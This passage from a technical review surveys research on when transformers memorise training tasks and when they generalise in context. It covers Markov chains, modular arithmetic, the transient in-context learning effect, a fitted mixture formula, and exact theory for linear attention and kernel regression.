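In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) worked with Markov chains, where both optimal predictors again have exact formulas. Each task is a chain with ten states, defined by a table T of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. They drew pools of K = 4 to 2,048 random tables and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of 512 states, each generated by one chain from the pool.

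They describe the network's behaviour with four strategies, which differ in what they take from the context and what they do with it:

| | Using single-state frequencies | Using state-pair frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Favours stored chains that visit the states about as often as the context does | Favours stored chains that make the moves seen in the context |
| Generalising | Predicts each state as often as it has occurred | Predicts the states that have tended to follow the current one |

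Both memorising strategies take a weighted average of the stored chains' predictions. Each chain's weight is its frequency in training multiplied by the likelihood of the context under that chain. The single-state strategy computes this likelihood by multiplying the chain's long-run probabilities of the states in the context. The pair strategy, which is the memorising predictor for this setting, multiplies the chain's probabilities T(i, j) of the observed moves from state i to state j.

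The generalising strategy for pairs gives the probability of moving from i to j as

(1 + n_ij) / (10 + n_i)

where n_i is the number of earlier moves from i and n_ij the number of those that went to j. If the sequence has left state 3 on 40 occasions and gone to state 7 on 12 of them, the prediction is 13/50, or 26%. This is the generalising predictor for the distribution from which Park and colleagues drew their tables.

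Two tests distinguish the strategies. Shuffling the context preserves single-state frequencies but destroys the information in pairs, so it worsens predictions only if the network uses pairs. To detect memorising, the researchers gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the K training chains than to K other random chains.

The strategy depended on both K and training time:

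| Chains in the pool | Early in training | Later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Memorising, single states | Memorising, pairs | Memorising, pairs |
| 64 | Generalising, single states | Generalising, pairs | Memorising, pairs |
| 2,048 | Generalising, single states | Generalising, pairs | Generalising, pairs |

After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of chains in the pool rose to 64 and then dropped abruptly. Above 64 chains, the network did almost as well on new chains as on those in the pool. With further training, the number of chains needed for generalisation went up, because networks trained on roughly 32 to 1,024 chains drifted back towards memorising. But in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, this threshold stayed in place when training was longer.

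Near the boundaries, networks mix strategies. Park and colleagues approximated each network's predictions by a weighted average of the four strategies' predictions, and the fit was nearly perfect. Weights chosen using only sequences from training chains also predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall, which is stronger evidence of mixing than a good fit alone. In networks that were memorising, the researchers could also read transition probabilities of training chains from the multilayer perceptron's weights.

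A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains, 1,024 in all, before it generalised from pairs. When each chain had only two states, even 2,048 chains were not enough. A two-state chain has two free probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain, so a network can store it much more easily.

The result for width seems to contradict Kirsch and colleagues, who found that larger networks generalise more readily. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained every network for 10,000 steps. When they gave every network the same total computation instead, smaller networks generalised more easily. They conclude that the earlier result arose because large networks learn faster. However, their evidence comes from Markov chains, and they did not repeat the image experiments. Equal computation also gives small networks far more training steps, so neither comparison changes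 size alone.

### Arithmetic rules without near misses

In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on rules of the form z = ax + by mod 29, where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. Each pair (a, b) is a task, so there are only 29² = 841 possible tasks. The network receives up to 32 examples of x, y and z and must predict z for the next x and y without being given a or b.

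In modular arithmetic, any two different rules agree on exactly 29 of the 841 possible inputs, so the stored rule that looks most similar to the new one is no better than any other wrong rule. In regression, by contrast, a stored task close to the new one gives a nearly correct answer. Success on new rules in modular arithmetic is therefore good evidence that a network computes the answer from the examples.

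He and colleagues kept some rules and some pairs (x, y) out of training, so a network could succeed on new inputs, new rules, both or neither. Success on new inputs depended on how many of the pairs had appeared in training, while success on new rules depended mainly on K. A six-layer network solved new rules when the training pool held at least 2⁸ (256) rules, about 30% of all possible rules, and its accuracy on the training rules fell at the same time.

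The figure of 256 comes from favourable conditions. It describes the best of three runs, at the best moment of training. With 256 rules, the six-layer network later lost much of its ability on new rules, but with 512 it did not. The researchers also chose the rules in groups of four that form a rectangle in the table of a and b, and put every rule into every batch equally often. With random batches, the networks could not learn any rules.

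The successful networks used two methods, which He and colleagues call ratio matching and modular regression. Suppose the hidden rule is 3x + 5y modulo 29, and the context includes the example (2, 3) with its answer, 21. Ratio matching works for the query (4, 6) because it is twice (2, 3), so the answer is twice 21, or 42, which is 13 modulo 29. It fails for (5, 6), which is not a multiple of (2, 3). Modular regression can answer this query if the context also includes (1, 0) with its answer, 3. The network can then write (5, 6) as 2 × (2, 3) + (1, 0) and get 42 + 3 = 45, which is 16 modulo 29.

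With very few examples, two-layer and four-layer networks both relied on ratio matching. With about ten, the four-layer network switched to modular regression and was almost always right, while the two-layer network kept using ratio matching. Ratio matching covers only a third of possible queries when given ten examples with ten different ratios, so the two-layer network did worse, although it could also solve unseen rules. A one-layer network could not solve unseen rules at all.

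Two examples determine any of the 841 rules, provided neither is a multiple of the other. A perfect memorising predictor therefore outperforms a perfect generalising one only at the start of a sequence. Networks trained on small pools still memorised, which suggests that they do so because a short list of rules is easier to learn, not because it allows a much lower loss.

### Different measures of memorising

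In all these settings, networks trained on few tasks did badly on new ones and networks trained on many did better. The thresholds, from 64 chains to 8,192 image tasks, are hard to compare, partly because the studies do not measure memorising in the same way:

| Study | Evidence of memorising |
|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | Accuracy is high from the start, or rises with more examples only on training tasks |
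| Chan and colleagues; Reddy | The network knows a label that the context does not contain |
| Park and colleagues | Predictions for a new chain are closer to training chains than to other random chains |
| He and colleagues | Accuracy is high on training rules and low on new ones |

The studies also use the term "in-context learning" differently. Chan et al. and Reddy contrast it with memorising, while He et al. also apply it to a network that uses the context to look up a stored rule.

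Wurgaft and colleagues applied their scale from 0 (generalising) to 1 (memorising) to classification and the drawing of balls from urns as well as to regression. They treat in-weights learning in classification and the retrieval of stored chains as versions of the memorising predictor. For each network they measured the distance d_G between its answers and the generalising predictor's, the distance d_M to the memorising predictor's, and the distance D between the two predictors. The network's position on the scale is

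½ + (d_G − d_M) / 2D

In all three settings, networks moved towards 0 as K increased with training time held fixed. A value of ½ can mean either that a network mixes the two predictors or that it is equally far from both and resembles neither, so Wurgaft and colleagues also report the distance to each predictor. The scale would also miss the most notable result with Zipfian data, that a network can store common classes and learn rare ones from the context. Such a network is good at both, but on the scale it can only move towards one predictor by moving away from the other.

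## How the balance shifts as training goes on

A network trained on a fixed pool of tasks can behave differently at different points in training. Park and colleagues trained a network on 64 Markov chains, and it generalised at first but had memorised the chains by the end. Researchers call it transience when a network loses an ability to handle new tasks as training continues on the same pool. It is easy to miss because the training loss keeps falling while it happens.

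### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training their networks on handwritten characters after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning had not yet peaked. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps. They used 1,600 classes with 20 images each, and only bursty sequences, so the query's class always appeared in the context.

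On a test of in-context learning with randomly assigned labels, like that of Chan and colleagues, the network's accuracy rose and then fell until the network could no longer learn in context. Meanwhile, it slowly got better at naming characters whose class did not appear in the context.

Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade when part of the training data required recall. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, copying a label from the context solved every training sequence, so it was not obvious why the network would stop doing it. They suggest that copying is never quite perfect. Attention gives some weight to every item in the context, so a little probability goes to the wrong label, and a network can lower its loss by storing the labels instead. They did not test this conjecture.

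With more classes, in-context accuracy peaked higher and fell more slowly. Even with the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 preserved the ability better than 1,600 classes of 160. A Zipfian distribution with α = 1 delayed the peak and slowed the decline, but with α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. Extra layers made no consistent difference. When the researchers replaced the images with word vectors from the LLaMA language models, accuracy rose and fell sooner, though that dataset was also smaller and still consisted of labelled items, not text.

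None of these changes made in-context learning last, but L2 regularisation, a close relative of weight decay, seemed to. At a suitable strength, in-context accuracy stayed level to the end of the run, while the stored labels faded. This suggests that copying labels from the context needs smaller weights than storing them. With too much regularisation, in-context learning became transient again, and the network stored no labels either.

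In-context learning lasted longer when the researchers applied weight decay only to the multilayer perceptrons or only to the image encoder, but not when they applied it only to attention. This fits earlier evidence that networks store facts in their multilayer perceptrons. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* even attributes the transience of in-context learning to regularisation of attention.

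Wider networks also kept the ability longer. Extra width helped networks trained on data that only recall could solve, but did not consistently help those trained on data that only copying could solve. Singh and colleagues conclude that recall and copying compete for space in the vectors that pass between layers, and that extra width reduces this competition.

### What takes its place

The method that takes over is not always plain recall. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a network with two attention layers and no multilayer perceptrons. The network learned 12,800 classes from contexts of two labelled characters.

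At the end of training, this network did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context. When the correct label was present but paired with the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label in 98.7% of cases. It was using its memory to decide which of the labels in the context belonged to the query. The researchers call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning".

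The hybrid also reuses part of the earlier circuit. The second-layer heads that copy a label barely change during the switch. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, the versions from after that layer had formed behaved much as they had with their own weights. The main change is in the first layer, where heads switch from attending to the previous position to attending to their own. Singh and colleagues argue that the slow growth of the hybrid helps in-context learning to appear, because both need the second layer.

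In-context learning persisted when the query image was instead identical to one in the context. This supports the earlier conjecture that copying loses out in the long run because the matching is imperfect.

### Passing through ridge regression

Regression networks can also lose the general method. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal reported this "forgetting" in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), for pools of 2⁴ to 2¹¹ tasks and networks of several sizes. Larger networks forgot more when the pool had at least 2⁸ tasks, and forgetting increased with the input dimension d.

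Carroll and colleagues followed the process in detail. For pools of 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising predictor. Their runs lasted 150,000 steps:

| Tasks in the pool | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
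| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Generalising |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Generalising |

To compare whole training runs, the researchers gave every network the same 512 sequences, all from one task that every pool contained, and recorded its predictions at about 2,200 points in training. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The second direction matched the difference between ridge regression and the memorising predictor, although the analysis had not used the formula for either.

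Networks trained on very small pools of tasks moved straight towards memorising. As the pools grew, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning away. Networks with pools above the threshold went to ridge regression and stayed there. The plot needs to be read with some caution, because its two directions capture only 27.5% of the variation and the method can produce similar curves from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the pattern because the turning points coincide with the changes in error on new tasks.

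They explain the detour by a trade-off between loss and complexity, which they take from a Bayesian theory of learning. The theory favours the solution with the lowest value of

n·ℓ + λ·log n

where n is the number of training sequences, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ is its local learning coefficient. This coefficient is roughly the number of weights that need precise values. Researchers estimate it by moving the weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rises.

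The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm, so a simple solution can be favoured early in training and a more accurate one later. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.001 but raises λ by 100, it becomes the favoured solution after about 1.4 million sequences. If it lowers the loss by only half as much, the switch takes about 3 million. A larger pool of tasks shrinks the advantage in loss and should raise λ, and both effects delay the switch.

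The measurements partly agree. The advantage in loss shrank as K grew, and λ was higher for networks that had memorised larger pools. λ overtook the value for ridge-like networks at about the pool size where transience began. But it stopped rising once pools exceeded 32 tasks, which the researchers had not expected, and they could not measure it for large pools because no network had memorised them.

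The theory also describes Bayesian updating rather than the gradient descent used to train real networks. It implies that ridge regression is always eventually replaced, but Carroll and colleagues never saw this happen above the threshold.

### A formula for the mixture

Wurgaft and colleagues turned a similar trade-off into a formula that gives numerical predictions. They borrowed an approach from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best response to a task under given limits. Their idea is that training gradually shifts a network's answers from one predictor to the other:

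prediction = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

The experiments used urns, linear regression and classification tasks. In classification, the pool consists of K items, each with a fixed label of 0 or 1. The network receives a long list of noisy, labelled items and then a query, which is another noisy version of an item in the list. The memorising predictor compares the query with the K stored items and does not use the list. The generalising predictor compares the query with the items in the list and uses the labels of those that match best.

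The share p depends on training time t, counted in steps, and on the pool:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

ΔL is the difference between the two predictors' average losses on tasks from the pool, where the memorising predictor normally has the lower loss. C_M and C_G are the complexities, in bits, of the memorising and generalising predictors. To estimate them, the researchers compressed each predictor's code and any data it needs with four compression programs, and took the smallest result. The memorising predictor has to store all K tasks, so C_M grows with the pool while C_G does not.

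The first term of η is the evidence in favour of memorising, which builds up during training. It grows more slowly than the number of steps because of the exponent 1 − α, which reflects an assumption that the loss falls as a power law and each further step teaches the network less. The second term is a fixed penalty on the more complex predictor. Early in training the penalty dominates and p is small. If memorising has the lower loss, the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty.

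The only free parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the networks' predictions, using 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and keeping the other 20% for testing. They did this for 72 configurations with different context lengths, dimensions and network widths, each with 11 training runs on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks.

| Setting | Average match with the network's predictions | Correlation of p with the network's position between the two predictors |
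|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

The last column is a stronger test because the researchers had not fitted the formula to those positions. All three parameters were necessary. Without α, the formula predicted much faster memorisation than occurred, and without β, it penalised complexity too heavily.

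However, the formula needs three separate parameters for each configuration, and the values from one network do not automatically carry over to another. β did follow a regular pattern, falling exponentially as the multilayer perceptron became wider, which is consistent with the stronger memorising of wide networks. The test combinations also came from the same range of pool sizes and training times as the rest, so they mostly show that the formula can interpolate within that range.

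The researchers also had to make some choices by hand. The formula does not apply at the very start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor, so they set a cut-off for when it begins to hold. In three classification configurations, the formula gave too little weight to memorising in small pools. For those configurations, they multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five, which largely solved the problem but has no independent justification.

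### How much did the formula predict?

Transience and the effect of K were known before the formula, so the formula explains them after the fact. Wurgaft and colleagues list three further results as "novel predictions", meaning that the results follow from the formula, but they do not show that they recorded any of these predictions before seeing the data.

According to the first, a network's position between the two predictors should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against t^(1−α). Urn networks with a configuration from the main experiments did follow such a curve, but the researchers fitted three more numbers to each run to draw it. The networks' curves also often levelled off early, as the regression curves did, and the formula does not allow this.

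The second prediction is that behaviour changes fastest when p is near ½. The measured speed of change comes from the same fitted curves, and an S-shaped curve is always steep around its middle. Much of the agreement with the prediction therefore comes from the choice of curve.

The third prediction concerns the time at which p reaches ½, and it is the closest to a real forecast. Setting η to zero gives

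t* = [log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The time to memorisation should grow faster than K, because increasing K raises the numerator and shrinks ΔL, and the exponent is greater than 1. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time.

Testing this prediction took new, much longer runs. Pools of up to 128 urns needed 100,000 steps, but the researchers trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. Even then, they had to use a decaying step size to see memorising. As predicted, the time needed for the shift towards memorising grew faster than K. But with the two largest pools, where the prediction matters most, the shift was slower than the formula implied.

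In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the time at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew only as K^0.47, but t* is a later time, when the network is halfway to memorising. A network can start to move away from ridge regression fairly early and still take very long to reach that halfway point.

The formula gives a finite t* for every pool of tasks on which memorising has the lower loss, though t* can be too long to observe. Gibson and colleagues instead hypothesise that a network never memorises above a certain number of tasks.

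### Does the network compute the formula?

A mixture of the two predictors can closely fit a network's outputs even if the network does not compute both and combine them. In the earlier example with slopes of +1 and −1, the memorising estimate for the new task was 0.83 after one reading and the generalising estimate was 0.24. A network that outputs 0.5 could be mixing them with a weight of p = 0.44 on the memorising estimate, or using a single procedure that happens to give 0.5, such as a blurred memory of the two slopes.

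A single answer can't settle this, but the formula has to use the same p for every context, so its success across many contexts is strong evidence about the network's answers. It is much weaker evidence about how the network produces them, and Wurgaft and colleagues state that they don't explain how gradient descent or the weights carry out the trade-off.

Other explanations fit the same sequence of behaviour. Turnbull and Simon, for instance, treat the generalising stage as incomplete memorisation, so the network would be gradually building one solution rather than developing two that compete.

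The circuit study by Singh and colleagues finds two methods, but they share a layer and help each other to develop. A weighted average of separate predictors leaves out this interaction. The final method is also neither of the two in the formula, but a hybrid: recall limited to the labels in the context. Wurgaft and colleagues could hardly have noticed such a hybrid in their classification experiments. With only two labels and at least 128 items in the list, both labels are nearly always present in the context, so the hybrid gives the same answers as plain recall.

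Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, offer a rival explanation for the urns, and it has no fitted parameters. They ask how much data each solution needs. To memorise K urns with m colours, a learner has to estimate about K × m probabilities. After n sequences of L draws, even an ideal learner's loss is still above the memorising predictor's by about

K·m / (2·n·L)

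With 512 urns and 32 colours, there are about 16,400 probabilities to estimate. At 128 draws per sequence, 1,280 sequences provide ten draws per probability, and the remaining excess is then about 0.05.

The generalising predictor only has to turn colour counts into predictions, which takes a table of about m² numbers (1,024 in this example) for any K. With many urns, a network can therefore learn the general rule long before it can memorise the urns, and the gap widens as K grows. One-layer transformers followed both time scales closely.

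In this account, too, the simpler solution comes first, but the simpler solution is the one with fewer numbers to estimate from data, not the one with the shorter computer program. The data needed for memorising grows roughly in proportion to K under this account, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time grows faster than K. Both results can be true because data is measured in sequences available for learning, and training time in the steps a network takes to use them.

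## Exact theory for linear attention

Researchers can derive the trained weights of a single layer of linear attention, along with its errors on seen and new tasks. This layer is much simpler than a full transformer, for which nobody can yet calculate what it will learn from a given pool of tasks. The layer can generalise from a fairly small pool even when its training loss is as low as it can reach.

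### From attention to a single matrix

In ordinary attention, the network computes a score for each pair of positions and passes the scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores instead. Lu and colleagues apply one such layer to in-context regression. Each position in the context holds an input x_i and its value y_i. The last position holds the new input x, with a 0 in place of the unknown value.

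The score of example i is x_iᵀMx, where M is a matrix of weights. The layer multiplies each y_i by its score and adds up the results:

prediction = (v/L) · Σ y_i (x_iᵀ M x)

where v is one more weight. Since M and x are the same for every example, they can move outside the sum:

prediction = xᵀ Γ h, with h = (d/L) · Σ y_i x_i

The context enters only through h, a vector of d numbers, and the d × d matrix Γ holds all the weights that matter. The softmax would prevent this rearrangement, because it makes each score depend on all the others. The complete layer has a few more terms, but Lu and colleagues drop those that should not help with the task. They keep one term that depends on the average of y², but its effect vanishes when d is large.

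The sum of y_i x_i can serve as an estimate of the task w. Without noise, y_i x_i equals x_i x_iᵀ w, and over many random inputs the average of x_i x_iᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the average of y_i x_i is w times a known constant. For example, if w is (2, −1) and the context contains the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), with values 1 and 3, the average of y_i x_i is (2, −1), which is exactly w. If the second input is instead (1, 0), with value 2, the average is (1.5, 0.5). This estimate is wrong because the two inputs overlap, and such overlaps cancel only in long contexts. Ridge regression corrects for the overlaps in each context separately, which linear attention cannot do because Γ is the same for every context.

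Wu and colleagues describe this computation as one step of gradient descent. Starting from w = 0, the squared error on the context falls fastest in the direction Σ y_i x_i. The matrix Γ sets the step size, which can differ between directions.

Training the layer means finding the Γ with the lowest squared error over all n training sequences. The prediction is a sum of products of an entry of x and an entry of h, weighted by the entries of Γ, so training is an ordinary linear regression with about d² unknowns. Adding a small penalty on large weights makes it a ridge regression, which has a single solution and an exact formula. This ridge regression runs over the training sequences and is separate from the one that serves as the generalising predictor within a context.

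### What the layer learns from a pool

Lu and colleagues scale the inputs so that w·x has variance 1 for every d. The vector h then equals w plus a disturbance, whose variance in each component is about

q = (1 + σ²) · d/L

The components of w have variance 1, so with ten times as many noise-free examples as dimensions, the disturbance has a tenth of the signal's variance.

With enough training sequences, Γ multiplies h by the factor r/(r + q) along each of the pool's principal directions, where r is the average squared component of the K training tasks along that direction. The factor is close to 1 where the training tasks are strong and close to 0 where they are weak. The two errors are then

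error on seen tasks = σ² + average of q·r / (r + q)

error on new tasks = σ² + average of (q² + q·r²) / (r + q)²

with the average taken over all d directions. For the full distribution of tasks, r is 1 everywhere. In a finite pool it varies, and a pool with fewer than d tasks leaves some directions out entirely, so r is 0 there and the layer ignores them.

To find how r varies, Lu and colleagues let all the counts go to infinity together. L and K grow in proportion to d, because it takes about d examples in a context to determine the d components of w, and about d tasks in the pool to show how tasks spread over d directions. The number of sequences grows in proportion to d², because the layer has about d² weights to fit. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with about 100 dimensions agree closely with the results.

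For noise-free data, contexts of 10d examples and a practically unlimited number of training sequences, the formulas give these errors:

| Training tasks per dimension (K/d) | Error on seen tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| unlimited | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Always answering zero would give an error of 1. As in full transformers, a larger pool makes the layer slightly worse on seen tasks and much better on new ones. Ridge regression would make no error here, because 10d noise-free examples determine w exactly. The layer's remaining error of 0.09 comes from using the same matrix for every context.

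The change becomes sharp when contexts are very long and the number of training sequences is even larger. Without noise, the gap between the two errors is then 1 − K/d when the pool has K < d tasks, and zero for larger pools. Each new task adds one direction to those the pool covers until it covers all d, so the behaviour changes at K = d. Noise widens the gap but does not move this point.

With shorter contexts, the gap shrinks smoothly, in proportion to 1/K for large pools. The memorising predictor's gap shrinks far more slowly. In 100 dimensions, it would need about ten million tasks before the nearest task gave a better answer than zero, even with unlimited context. Linear attention needs only a few hundred tasks to come close to its best possible error.

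### How many sequences, and how long

The error on new tasks does not fall steadily as the number of training sequences grows. With unlimited tasks, very long contexts and almost no penalty on large weights, it is

- 1 − n/d² + σ²/(1 − n/d²) when n is below d²
- σ² · n/(n − d²) when n is above d²

For σ² = 0.01, the error drops to 0.20 at n = 0.9d², climbs to about 1 at 0.99d², and grows without limit as n approaches d². Beyond d² it falls again, to 0.11 at 1.1d² and 0.02 at 2d². Statisticians call this double descent. At the peak, the layer has just enough weights to fit every training value exactly, including the noise, which requires very large weights. With more sequences, an exact fit is impossible and the noise averages out. A stronger penalty on large weights flattens the peak.

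Longer contexts can also increase the error on new tasks. If K is smaller than both d and n/d, and the data is noisy, this error grows without limit as contexts lengthen in both training and testing. In a long context, h has almost no component along the directions missing from the pool, so the training data barely constrains Γ there. The fitted weights can become huge, which causes large errors on new tasks that have a component in those directions. This failure depends on the weak penalty, and Lu and colleagues show that a penalty that increases with context length could prevent it.

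Wu and colleagues prove a bound for a finite number of sequences, trained on one after the other. Beyond a term that shrinks quickly as training proceeds, the layer's excess error is at most about

(signal variance + σ²) · D · log(n)/n

where D is an effective dimension. It is never more than d², and it is much smaller when the inputs vary mainly along a few directions. If the variance of the inputs halves from each direction to the next, the bound falls roughly as L²/n however large d is. In experiments with such inputs, going from 10 to 100 dimensions made little difference.

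This bound does not distinguish the number of tasks from the number of sequences, because each task comes with only one sequence. In Lu and colleagues' theory, the layer needs on the order of d² sequences, but these can be drawn from on the order of d tasks.

Wu and colleagues also compare the trained layer with ridge regression. The two have the same error, up to a constant factor, if the noise is at least about as strong as the signal and test contexts are about as long as training contexts. Ridge regression is far better in the table above, where there is no noise. It can also do better when test contexts are shorter than training contexts. For example, if the input variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a layer trained on 400 examples per context but tested on 100 has an excess error of order 0.2, compared with 0.1 for ridge regression.

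### Checks on full transformers

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiments with networks closer to real transformers. These networks had softmax attention and, in most cases, multilayer perceptrons, and all of them showed double descent. In the theory, the peak occurs when the number of sequences is proportional to d². The measured exponents were 2.13 and 2.08 for networks with two and three full blocks, and 1.66 for softmax attention alone. Lu and colleagues do not expect such a peak in large language models, which rarely train on the same example twice.

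They also varied the number of tasks for the two-block network. For 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, the gap between the errors on new and seen tasks followed nearly the same curve when plotted against K/d, as the theory predicts. The gap approached zero slightly before K = d. A small gap is weak evidence of generalisation by itself, because a network that always outputs zero also has almost no gap.

This threshold is also much lower than the roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension that Raventós and colleagues found with much larger networks. They trained those networks on 128 million sequences, while Lu and colleagues used 10d² in this test, or 64,000 at most. The experiment therefore supports the scaling with d, but does not show that a transformer needs only d tasks however long it trains.

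### Different training and test tasks

The theory so far assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the pool. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey and colleagues extend it to training and test tasks that favour different directions. The error then has an extra term that measures the mismatch. A direction adds most to this term when it is strong in the test tasks but weak in the training tasks, because Γ shrinks h almost to zero along that direction.

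When the mismatch is large, adding training tasks can make the network worse. In one of their examples, with 120 dimensions and contexts of 240 examples, the strength of the training tasks declines evenly from the first direction to the last. If all test tasks lie along the weakest direction, a layer trained on very few tasks makes predictions close to zero, and its error is about 1.01. With unlimited tasks and sequences, the formula gives an error of about 1.15. The error is higher because the layer now passes on the disturbance in h along all the strong directions, where these test tasks have no component, and still suppresses most of h along the weakest direction.

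Matching the training tasks to the test tasks is not always best either. When K/d is low, the theoretical error can be lower if the training tasks concentrate more strongly than the test tasks on the leading directions. A small pool of tasks then covers a few important directions well instead of many badly. This advantage fades as the pool grows, and too much concentration increases the error.

Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and varied the test tasks. The rank correlation between their measure of mismatch and the resulting errors was 0.99. A much simpler measure, which leaves out pool size and context length, reached 0.96, so this test supports the general idea of alignment more than the exact formula.

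### How the errors change during training

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculate the whole course of training for a similar layer and a specific, finite set of training sequences. The training loss is a quadratic function of the weights, shaped like a bowl. Along each axis of the bowl, a weight that starts at zero follows

weight at time t = final weight · (1 − e^(−Λt))

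where Λ is the curvature of the loss along that axis. Steep directions settle quickly and shallow ones slowly.

With d = 10 and L = 100, the layer has 110 relevant weights. When Bai and Huang trained it on 10 sequences, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 sequences, both losses fell. Bai and Huang interpret the first result as memorisation and the second as generalisation. They note that the change between them is not strictly a phase transition, because they do not take the sizes to infinity.

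Each of their training sequences has its own task, so K and n are always equal. Going from 10 to 100 therefore adds both tasks and data for fitting the same 110 weights. With 10 sequences, the data don't constrain the weights along at least 100 of the 110 axes, and those weights stay at zero. The rising test loss could therefore be ordinary overfitting to 10 sequences, which would happen even if the number of tasks had no effect of its own. The solution also holds when several sequences share a task, so the same method could separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data by changing K while keeping n fixed.

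### A layer that cannot look up tasks

Linear attention cannot represent the memorising predictor's weighted average of stored tasks, which is the main objection to using it as a model of the transition. It can only estimate w by multiplying h by a fixed matrix, so if every y in the context doubles, the estimate doubles too, even when no task in the pool is that large.

The slopes +1 and −1 in the two-task pool have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, the same as slopes drawn from the standard normal distribution. With enough sequences, a linear attention layer trained on these two slopes therefore ends up with the same weights as one trained on unlimited slopes. It generalises after only two tasks because its weights cannot encode that there were only two. Lu and colleagues' calculations confirm this for many dimensions, where the trained matrix depends on the pool only through the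 average of its tasks and their average squares and products.

Even below K = d, the layer stores the directions in which the training tasks lie, not the individual tasks as the memorising predictor does. It would therefore do almost as well on a new task made by mixing training tasks as on the training tasks themselves. Full transformers behave differently. The networks of Raventós and colleagues still failed on tasks halfway between two training tasks, even with 32 training tasks in 8 dimensions, well above the layer's threshold.

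For the same reason, the theory cannot reproduce transience, which Carroll and colleagues observed in pools with more tasks than dimensions. In linear attention, the loss has one minimum, and training moves directly towards it. The error on new tasks may fall and then rise as the slower weights fit noise, but the output is always a fixed matrix times h and never becomes a lookup.

The theory partly answers the original question of why a network that misses the lowest possible training loss still learns something useful. A linear attention layer cannot reach that loss because of its form, but training finds the best solution that this form allows. That solution depends only on a summary of how tasks are spread, and a pool somewhat larger than d already provides a good one. The best matrix for the pool is then also nearly the best for new tasks, so nothing in training has to favour generalisation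 directly.

A full transformer can also represent the lookup, so this can explain at most why a general method is available to it early and from few tasks. The scaling with dimension may also carry over to full transformers. When Raventós and colleagues doubled d and L together, keeping L/d fixed as the theory does, the threshold roughly doubled.

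## Kernel theory: generalising as incomplete memorising

Kernel regression can approximate the lookup that linear attention cannot represent, and theorists can still calculate what it learns from a given amount of data. Turnbull and Simon use it to follow in-context regression from the first training sequence to full memorising. They conclude that ridge regression is roughly the memorising predictor without its more complicated parts.

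### Learning with fixed features

Kernel regression treats the context and the new input as one long vector z with (d + 1)L + d entries. To answer a new z, it compares z with all n training sequences:

prediction = a₁·k(z, z₁) + a₂·k(z, z₂) + … + a_n·k(z, z_n)

The kernel k is a fixed formula for the similarity between two vectors, such as one that decays with the distance between them. Training only sets the numbers a, so that the predictions fit the training answers. This amounts to choosing a long list of features of z in advance, such as products of its entries, and running a linear regression on them. Ordinary neural networks also adjust the features, which researchers call feature learning. But with suitable starting weights, very wide networks train much like kernel regression, so theorists often use it as a simpler substitute.

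For a given distribution of data, each kernel has a set of building blocks called eigenfunctions, and each eigenfunction has a number called its eigenvalue, λ. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, show that kernel regression learns approximately the fraction

λ / (λ + c)

of each eigenfunction. The number c is the same for all eigenfunctions and falls as n grows. The fractions add up to at most n, so the eigenfunctions compete for a limited supply of data. Suppose that ten eigenfunctions have eigenvalue 1 and a thousand have eigenvalue 0.001. After 19 training examples, kernel regression has learned about 91% of each of the ten and 1% of each of the thousand. It takes about 510 examples to learn half of each of the thousand. Researchers call this preference for large eigenvalues spectral bias.

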